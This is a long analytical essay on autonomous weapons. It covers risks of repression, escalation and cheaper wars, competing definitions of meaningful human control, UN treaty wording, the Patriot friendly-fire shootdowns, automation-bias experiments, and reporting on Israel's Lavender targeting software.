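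Repressive governments already have the factories to make autonomous weapons. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd has to rely on soldiers or police, who may refuse, take bribes or change sides. Autonomous weapons would remove many of those people from the decision, and Russell notes that the weapons are immune to "bribery or pleas for mercy". The ICRC expects that if states develop anti-personnel autonomous weapons for war, the weapons will spread to law enforcement. It thinks using them there would probably be incompatible with human rights law, which permits force only as a last resort.

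This argument about repression rests on reasoning alone. It is persuasive for massacres and assassinations but weaker for everyday control, because a drone cannot question a suspect or guard a prison. The government would still depend on technicians, who could refuse orders or sabotage the weapons. But it would need the loyalty of far fewer people, so the scale argument also applies to a ruler's use of these weapons against his or her own population.

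### Escalation at machine speed

Altmann and Sauer, who describe machine-speed escalation and favour a ban, concede that such escalation would occur only if both sides had autonomous weapons.

A weapon that waits for a person to decide may lose to a faster one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to let software decide when to fire. In a political crisis, two countries' swarms may patrol close to each other, and each must react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second. If one swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, the other swarm returns fire, and the two countries are fighting before either government has decided to. Neither side could have tested this encounter in advance, because it depends on how two secret programs react to each other.

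Algorithms have run out of control in this way in civilian life. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped make American share prices plunge until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. No authority can halt two hostile armies at once the way a stock exchange can halt everyone's trading.

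The military precedents are false warnings of attack. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, as Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). During the Cold War, people generally had at least ten minutes to check such a warning. If two swarms met at close range, no one would have time to catch the error. All these events are analogies, so they make the mechanism plausible but don't show how likely it is between autonomous weapons.

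People may also escalate because they fear the other side's speed. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), by Burgess Laird of the American policy institute RAND, considers a confrontation between the United States and Russia. Each side might strike first because it expected to be crippled if it waited. Once fighting began, events could move too fast for political leaders to control. If one side slowed its attacks to signal that it wanted to talk, the other side's software might treat the lull as an opening and press forward.

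Laird's most worrying case involves nuclear weapons. He imagines NATO, around 2030, using autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in the Russian territory of Kaliningrad to drive back a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks, so even if all the software worked as intended, Moscow might conclude that NATO was trying to disarm it and might use its nuclear weapons while it still could.

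Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, examined similar risks in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". He traced them to the faster operations of autonomous weapons and to reduced human control over battlefield choices, according to GovAI's summary of his talk, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argue that fear of a quick defeat could escalate a conflict by encouraging a country to turn to nuclear weapons sooner, but that autonomous systems might also give leaders more time.

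RAND also ran a wargame to explore whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed. *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), a RAND interview with the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, describes a scenario in which China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. The fighting escalated until people died, and after the first deaths "it was a different game". Wong's team had thought that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring much. Wong says the machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage.

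*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, RAND's report on its wargame, attributes inadvertent escalation to the speed of the autonomous systems. The players also showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, so they were using a setting that increased the risk of an accident as a diplomatic signal. The report also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

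One wargame cannot show how likely an outcome is. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios. The machines in a wargame also behave as its designers expect them to. The game is useful for revealing possibilities that nobody had listed, such as using autonomy settings as signals.

The best reply comes from Horowitz's 2026 article, which mainly concerns AI and nuclear weapons. He argues that militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control over escalation, so both have reasons not to hand decisions to software they don't trust. He expects the risk to be highest early on, when enthusiasm exceeds a system's performance, and to fall as users learn what the system can do. He says the evidence to settle the dispute does not exist yet.

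His argument is most reassuring where a mistake could start a nuclear war, because governments are extremely careful there. It is weaker for cheap drones at sea or along a border, because commanders can accept losing a few and may test them less. States can lower that risk without waiting for a treaty. According to Breaking Defense, participants in a wargame by two American research institutions concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused or cheated.

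### A lower price for starting wars

Autonomous weapons could make war more likely even if they work perfectly and obey the law. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. If machines replace a country's soldiers, fewer of them die, voters object less, and leaders find it easier to attack a weaker country. Between equally strong countries, the same change encourages small clashes that can grow into larger wars.

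Safer wars could still kill more people if they became more frequent. If autonomous weapons halved the deaths in each war but leaders started three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add two indirect harms. A country that can't inflict casualties on an army of machines may turn to terrorism or assassination, and having fewer people on the battlefield leaves fewer witnesses to war crimes.

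The evidence that autonomous weapons would make leaders more likely to use force comes mostly from remotely piloted drones and wargames. Altmann and Sauer write that uncrewed systems have already had this effect, and they cite wargames in support. In the RAND game, players cared much more once people died. This suggests that they were more willing to take risks with machines, but also that a clash between machines might stay limited if nobody is killed.

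Piloted drones and cruise missiles already let a country attack without risking its pilots, so autonomy changes little for a short bombing campaign. It would matter more if machines could replace ground troops in an invasion or occupation, which requires much more than finding and hitting targets. Even then, an aggressor would avoid casualties only while its victim lacked similar weapons, which could strike the aggressor's own soldiers and cities. Russell doubts that machines could fight wars on people's behalf, because he thinks wars end when death and destruction become unbearable for at least one side. The spread of autonomous weapons might therefore deter some wars that a country would be more willing to start if it alone had them.

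### The strategic case for having them

That possibility is part of the case for letting smaller states acquire autonomous weapons. A country facing a stronger neighbour usually has fewer aircraft, tanks and trained soldiers. Cheap autonomous drones could help it inflict heavy losses on an invader without having to match those forces. Laird lists the advantages military planners hope to gain from autonomous weapons, including swarms of hundreds or thousands of expendable craft, resistance to jamming, and savings on the large rotating teams that fly today's drones.

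RAND's more recent *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and colleagues, examines whether AI favours quantity over quality. In the past, a force that relied on numbers had to spend more overall to overcome better equipment. AI-enabled robots could make the larger force the cheaper one, according to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, an account of the report. Owners could store the robots for years, like missiles, and test them only occasionally. Autonomous decoys could also help a weaker army hide.

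This assessment of what AI could do doesn't establish that smaller states would gain an advantage. Cheap drones help a small country against a large one that relies on expensive tanks and ships, but they help less if the large country can also build drones by the million, as Russia has. Short-range drones are well suited to stopping a column of tanks that has crossed the border, while long-range drones, or small ones that a larger aircraft carries close to their targets, are also good for a surprise attack. Short-range drones may therefore make a crisis more stable, and drones that can reach distant targets may make it less stable, even though both could run the same software.

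Some weaker states don't seem to regard these weapons as an equaliser. When Russell warned diplomats in Geneva in 2015 that autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction, he was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not with the Americans and British. He suspects that their governments wanted to keep their military superiority. Diplomats' reactions are weak evidence, however, and these came long before the war in Ukraine showed what a smaller country could do with cheap drones.

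Defences will also improve, which limits both the dangers and the benefits. Altmann and Sauer mention microwaves, lasers, nets, fences and trained hunting birds. Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* reports that Russell has suggested electromagnetic weapons or a defensive cloud of drones. Attackers can respond by sending more drones at once. Altmann and Sauer thought in 2017 that the outcome was unclear. Ukraine's plan for automated interceptors suggests that defence will also push armies towards autonomy.

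Fear of falling behind gives even reluctant states a reason to acquire these weapons. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for tasks that require faster-than-human reactions. But he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider. Russell accepts this reasoning, and told the Lords that if autonomous weapons can decide a conflict, Britain was committing "military suicide" by renouncing them while opposing a treaty that would bind its enemies. He wants a treaty to remove the need to match rivals, which would work only if they complied.

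## What does meaningful human control mean?

Instead of accepting a ban, a government can respond to these dangers by promising that people will stay in control of its weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". His ministry's 2011 doctrine was less firm. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and it called letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor readings "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal if the software properly assessed the law of armed conflict.

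Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements and introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons. Somebody always sets some limits on an autonomous weapon's mission, if only by choosing where to launch it, so a government can say that almost any weapon is under human control. The group added "meaningful" to exclude such token control.

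The group set out three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing each target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group wanted this control over every individual attack because it thought control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

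The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on quickly. At the first CCW expert meeting, in May 2014, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. Campaigners were already citing meaningful human control in support of a ban that year, according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Few of these supporters had said in detail what the control consisted of.

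### Three accounts of control

According to the main accounts of meaningful human control, a person does not have control merely by pressing a button when a machine prompts them. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) gives the example of a person who fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. The accounts differ on what else that person would need to have control.

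Roff and Moyes look at the whole system of people and institutions around the weapon. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate. A person must act while that information is current, there must be a way to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable.

Proponents of meaningful human control want it before, during and after a war. Beforehand, designers decide how an autonomous weapon behaves and how it fails, and armies train its users and tell them where they may use it. This guidance matters because even a reliable weapon is predictable only in surroundings that its users understand. During the war, commanders weigh the likely results of using the weapon in a particular place. Afterwards, the authorities hold people responsible, and the prospect of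 this should make everyone more careful from the start.

Roff and Moyes's strictest demand is for control at the tactical level, where forces carry out particular attacks, so a general's approval of a campaign does not count as control over the attacks within it. In their view, an autonomous weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to and judges whether the new attack is legal. They fear that as weapons range more widely, armies will call ever larger operations a single "attack", so that one legal judgement covers more and more strikes. But they acknowledge that the law doesn't settle how long one attack may last or how far apart its targets may be.

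Horowitz and Scharre start from the way armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide. At least 30 countries had defensive systems, such as the Phalanx, that can fire by themselves. Hardly anybody considers these weapons out of control. States would be unlikely to adopt a definition that ruled them out, and such a definition would also miss whatever is new about autonomy.

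In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, proposed a stricter standard. It would require commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a means of quickly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that armies have lacked perfect awareness of their targets since at least the catapult, and that even a rock can't be called back once it is thrown.

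Their own account has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers have tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, so that they can control it effectively.

Meaningful human control does not require any one person to know everything about an attack. A pilot who drops a bomb may rely on the people who chose the target, as long as everyone involved answers for their own part.

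This reasoning from precedent works well against a general duty to be able to recall weapons, but less well for weapons that search for a long time. A rock lands within seconds, close to where the thrower aimed it, while a munition that circles for hours can encounter situations its user had no chance to foresee.

The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, begin with what makes people responsible for any action. They adapt a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The process doesn't respond to reasons when, for example, someone with severe agoraphobia sees an injured stranger in the street, knows that helping would be right and safe, and still can't go outside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat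 a weapon as part of the process through which soldiers act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

The first condition, *tracking*, requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is how the system would respond if the facts were different. For example, it should detect children at the target and hold back, but also correctly recognize when no children are there.

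A good record doesn't prove that a weapon meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It got good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A weapon that recognised tanks by a similarly accidental cue would fail the condition even if it hit only tanks.

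The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for it, because they chose to drink.

Tracing can fail even if everybody means well. Suppose the programmers know the software's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the software. Then nobody both understands the software and feels responsible for its use. The result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

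The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count, provided they are human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore accept that a weapon is under meaningful human control even if a commander knows it cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the blame clearly falls on the commander. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) sets out an opposing argument, that the system must respond to reasons that really do justify an action, and not just to whatever motivates the person in charge. If Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are right, a warlord's drone could be under perfect meaningful human control, and requiring such control would protect civilians only in combination with the rest of the law.

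### One loitering munition, three verdicts

Suppose scouts spot an enemy artillery battery in farmland. An hour later, a commander launches a loitering munition with one warhead. It will spend up to two hours searching 40 square kilometres for self-propelled guns, which are large guns on tracked vehicles, and will dive onto the first one its software recognises. Jamming has cut the radio link, so nobody can call the munition back. The munition did well in tests, and the commander has trained with it. The search area also contains about 20 tractors and harvesters that look rather like self-propelled guns from above.

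Horowitz and Scharre's account would probably allow the launch, because the commander has made a conscious decision about a known type of target in a known area. The lack of a link doesn't matter. The main condition is that the commander knows enough about the farm machinery and the software's mistakes to judge whether the attack is lawful.

The munition would probably fail Roff and Moyes's standard. Its single warhead makes this one attack, but the scouts' information will be three hours old by the end of the search, and there is no way to intervene. Roff and Moyes don't require a person to intervene. Another system or process could do it, so an onboard program that aborts the attack when it detects people nearby might be enough. If the munition carried four warheads and flew on to another village after its first strike, it would probably need a new order.

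The tracking condition requires a weapon to respond to its commander's reasons as circumstances on the ground change. Suppose the crew abandons its gun beside a road and a family stops next to it. The commander would want to call off the strike, but the software detects a gun and the munition dives. The weapon fails the tracking condition, however rarely it mistakes a harvester for a gun. The commander could solve this by choosing a place where families cannot turn up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven approve of a similar solution for self-driving cars, which can be given separate lanes if they don't cope well with cyclists. The tracing condition then requires someone who knows how the software handles farm machinery and accepts responsibility for the result.

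All three accounts would forbid the launch if the commander and the designers had never considered the farm machinery. They disagree about what is required after launch. Horowitz and Scharre ask for nothing more from the commander, Roff and Moyes want some way to intervene, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the system to respond to what happens. A treaty that used the phrase "meaningful human control" without defining it would let each government pick the account that suits its weapons.

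### Control by limits

A commander who can neither watch nor recall a weapon can still restrict it in advance by limiting the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. Article 36 noted in 2013 that people already justified ships' anti-missile guns on the grounds that the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and controls where and for how long the gun is switched on. The group complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight such limits should be. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, Cook proposes using time, geography and "discernment" to judge whether a weapon is under meaningful human control.

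A simple formula shows how much the limits can achieve:

expected wrong strikes = lookalikes per square kilometre × area searched × chance of misidentifying each one

The farmland in the example has 0.5 lookalikes per square kilometre. If the software misidentifies 2 percent of them, a search of 40 square kilometres produces 0.4 wrong strikes on average, or 40 in every hundred missions. With the same software, a search of 2 square kilometres produces 0.02, or two in every hundred missions, which is 20 times fewer. The table adds less favourable cases.

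| Search | Lookalikes per sq km | Area (sq km) | Error rate | Expected wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, wide area | 0.5 | 40 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Farmland, small area | 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Farmland, small area, fog | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Trucks in a town | 200 | 2 | 2% | 8 |

A limit on area is not enough on its own, because an area that is safe for one type of target may be far too large for another. In the last row, for example, military trucks have hundreds of civilian lookalikes.

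The formula assumes that the weapon inspects every lookalike once and attacks everything it identifies as a target. It also assumes that lookalikes are spread evenly and that the error rate from testing holds in combat. A munition with one warhead can make only one wrong strike, so the useful figure for the wide search is the 33 percent chance that it would mistake at least one of the 20 lookalikes for a target. The risk is lower if the munition may find a real gun first. Errors may also cluster because munitions with the same software share its weaknesses, so a commander who expected an occasional mistake could face many at once.

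Longer searches add risk in two ways. First, more lookalikes arrive. If ten drive into the wide area every hour, a four-hour search meets 60 of them instead of 20, and the expected number of wrong strikes rises from 0.4 to 1.2. Second, the weapon scans the same objects repeatedly. If every scan carried a separate 2 percent risk, ten scans of one harvester would raise the risk to 18 percent, and a group of munitions with enough warheads would make an expected 3.7 wrong strikes on the original 20 lookalikes. If the software always classifies the same harvester the same way, repeated scans add no risk. The actual effect of repeated scans is probably somewhere between these two cases.

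The commander's information at launch also becomes less reliable with time. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that control over projectiles in general weakens as the time between the decision and its effects grows, and as it becomes less certain what might happen in between.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have since scattered for cover, and under the American rules it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one. If the tanks move at 30 kilometres an hour, they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of 314 square kilometres. With the farmland figures, searching all of it would produce about three wrong strikes. Keeping to the original area would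 be much safer, but most of the tanks would escape. Commanders will often face this trade-off, which will give them a reason to set loose limits unless somebody else sets the limits.

Limiting the number of strikes caps the damage but doesn't make any one strike more accurate. The formula also leaves out harm to people standing near a real target. It is least useful for weapons that target people, because counting lookalikes before launch would miss soldiers who surrender later.

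### Judgment, control or both

The American directive's wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", dates from 2012, a year before the British phrase. American officials object that "control" implies too much supervision. They also argue, as quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still approve its recommended strikes by reflex, exercising little or no judgment. Both sides therefore object to an operator who approves strikes without thinking, which campaigners would rule out with the word "meaningful" and the Americans with "judgment".

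The American phrase has its own weak point, the word "appropriate". Just Security notes that the standard has no agreed definition, and that the United States said in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. The U.S. Department of Defense also wrote it as a design requirement. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement, but this doesn't guarantee that they will. A separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care.

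The UN wording has changed several times as diplomats sought terms both camps could accept. The July 2024 draft used "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", according to Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). "Involvement" is a weak requirement, since even a person who only watches for a light bulb to come on is involved. By 2025 the phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control" and uses "context-appropriate", which is closer to the American "appropriate", instead of "meaningful".

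The compromise did not settle the main disagreement. According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair of the UN talks asked delegates whether the new phrase would allow people to exercise control indirectly, for example before the system selects a target. If it does, the commander in the farmland example might satisfy it by setting limits before launch. If it doesn't, someone would need to follow the munition during its search.

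The chair moved the phrase on human control from the draft's part on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to LAWS, Reaching Critical Will reported in early 2026. The move suggests that human control is an extra requirement and not just a summary of existing law, although Turkey later rejected this reading. A later change put "control" before "judgment". Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to the United Nations transcript. Without that clarification, "human" might describe only the judgment, and a computer could supply the control.

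Some campaigners care more about the conditions attached to the phrase than about its wording. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) accepts either "meaningful human control" or the UN version. It objects to the removal of an earlier passage requiring the effects of LAWS to be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. These are close to the qualities Roff and Moyes asked for in 2016. Removing this requirement probably weakened the draft more than any change of adjective did.

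Allied armies also use different phrases. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares them. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The British Ministry of Defence, whose doctrine provoked the phrase "meaningful human control", now uses the phrase itself and says it achieves such control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Australia had not chosen a standard in its published doctrine when the article appeared. The article describes a hypothetical Australian officer who has 90 seconds to approve a target proposed by an ally's software and asks a legal adviser whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. In practice, according to the article, Australian commanders follow whichever standard the ally built into the software.

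### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" that seems to settle the problem but only shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who support the concept, observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that states agree only that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force.

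The people who introduced the phrase left its definition open. Article 36 (2016) says that it always offered the phrase as a way to structure the debate. Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" as a sign that states still have to define the control they want, and they expect the decision about where to draw the line to be political. Leaving the term undefined is reasonable in a discussion paper, but a treaty should define it.

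A better defence is that vagueness alone does not disqualify a rule, since the law of armed conflict already contains vague ones. Under the rule of proportionality, for example, nobody can say exactly how many civilian deaths would be "excessive" for the destruction of one radar. Article 36 wrote in 2013 that no one can explain where the tipping point lies and that finding it takes moral judgement. Armies teach the rule anyway, and lawyers apply it by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information.

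The comparison only partly answers the charge. Proportionality requires a commander to compare expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, and people argue about how much weight to give each. With human control, states still disagree about whether to assess the weapon itself, the wider situation or each attack. Two lawyers could agree on every fact about the munition over the farmland and still disagree about whether it matters that nobody can recall it.

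Engineers also have to apply a control rule years before anyone uses the weapon. A commander can judge whether a particular attack is "excessive," but an engineer can't work out from "meaningful" how many hours a munition may search. The philosophers' account doesn't provide that detail by itself. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which tries to make tracking and tracing usable for designers, calls them high-level requirements and notes that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system would need to meet them.

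How precisely "meaningful human control" needs to be defined depends on the phrase's purpose. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two views. One treats meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing law. A loose definition does little harm there, because existing law still determines what is legal. The other view treats it as a new rule, which could forbid a weapon even if that weapon could be used in compliance with existing law. Governments asked to give up such a weapon will reasonably want to know exactly what the new rule requires.

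Lawmakers can make a vague standard more precise without replacing it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the US Senate's Armed Services Committee approved a draft law in June 2026 that elaborates on "appropriate levels of human judgment". Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. An inspector could check each of these features. These requirements also go further than Horowitz and Scharre's, since a munition that nobody can reach after launch might not meet them. The draft keeps the general phrase alongside the list, so commanders would still have to use judgement in situations that the list doesn't cover.

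## Does human control work in practice?

Requiring a person to approve or supervise attacks prevents mistakes only if that person notices them. In 2003, American soldiers operating a missile-defence system could have stopped it from shooting down two friendly aircraft, but failed both times. Experiments since then have found that people sometimes follow wrong advice from computers, and that future officers do so less often than other young adults. How many errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on how much time they have and whether they can check the computer's advice against anything besides its own data.

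### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, where a computer can more easily mistake one object for another. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode.

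On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both people on board. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the crew. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They checked for the coded radio reply that identifies friendly aircraft and got none, probably because a power fault had disabled the Tornado's equipment without the jet's crew knowing.

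The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but that the computer's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second identification system. They had been trained to fire early and trust the Patriot. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

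Commanders responded by adding a human step. Units put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare for an attack. Because the units were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the false target and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. According to Hawley, the officer either hadn't known or had forgotten what the order would do.

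Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American Patriot units fired at 11 supposed threats in that war, and that two of them, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so the system shot down only about one for every 20,500 flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted just nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or one for every 4,000 or more friendly flights. When real threats are that rare, even a very low error rate makes a large share of the alarms false, and crews who trust every alarm will shoot down friendly aircraft. The board found that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions, and it recommended more operator control.

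The crews were poorly prepared to exercise that control. The Army's inquiry concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard" and criticised training that emphasised routine drills. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. The job itself was hard. A general who asked for Hawley's help described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

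Officially, American air-defence systems had always been under "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined this requirement and that officials would declare it met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It causes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

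*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment on the subject, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds to study an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most timed rounds, after answering, they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser was described as extensively tested or still in training, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

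Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. On an index combining knowledge of AI, familiarity and experience, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20 percent at the lowest score to 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a form of beginner's overconfidence.

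However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment is better evidence of who tends to rely on AI than of how often a trained operator would approve a wrong target.

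*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer to that question. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, adjusted for practice scores and other differences. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public barely distinguished between them.

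These results are encouraging, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from military training. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. None of them was tired or under fire. The design may also have reduced automation bias, because participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer who reviews a computer's list of targets sees the computer's answer first.

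The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. Their distrust was probably lower than this figure suggests, because it seems to count people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the analysis included every easier round with AI advice.

People may check better software less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The total number of mistakes can still fall as software improves. If a system makes ten errors and its reviewer catches three, seven remain, while a system that makes one error leaves one even if the reviewer has stopped checking.

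### AI-proposed targets in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military had used software called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the software was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The military replied that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

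The admission that Lavender's lists were poorly checked came from the unnamed officers, though Gault attributes it to the military itself. Kahn and colleagues consider reports that reviews lasted seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, commanders set much of the risk to civilians before any analyst looked at a name. The public evidence doesn't establish how long the reviews took.

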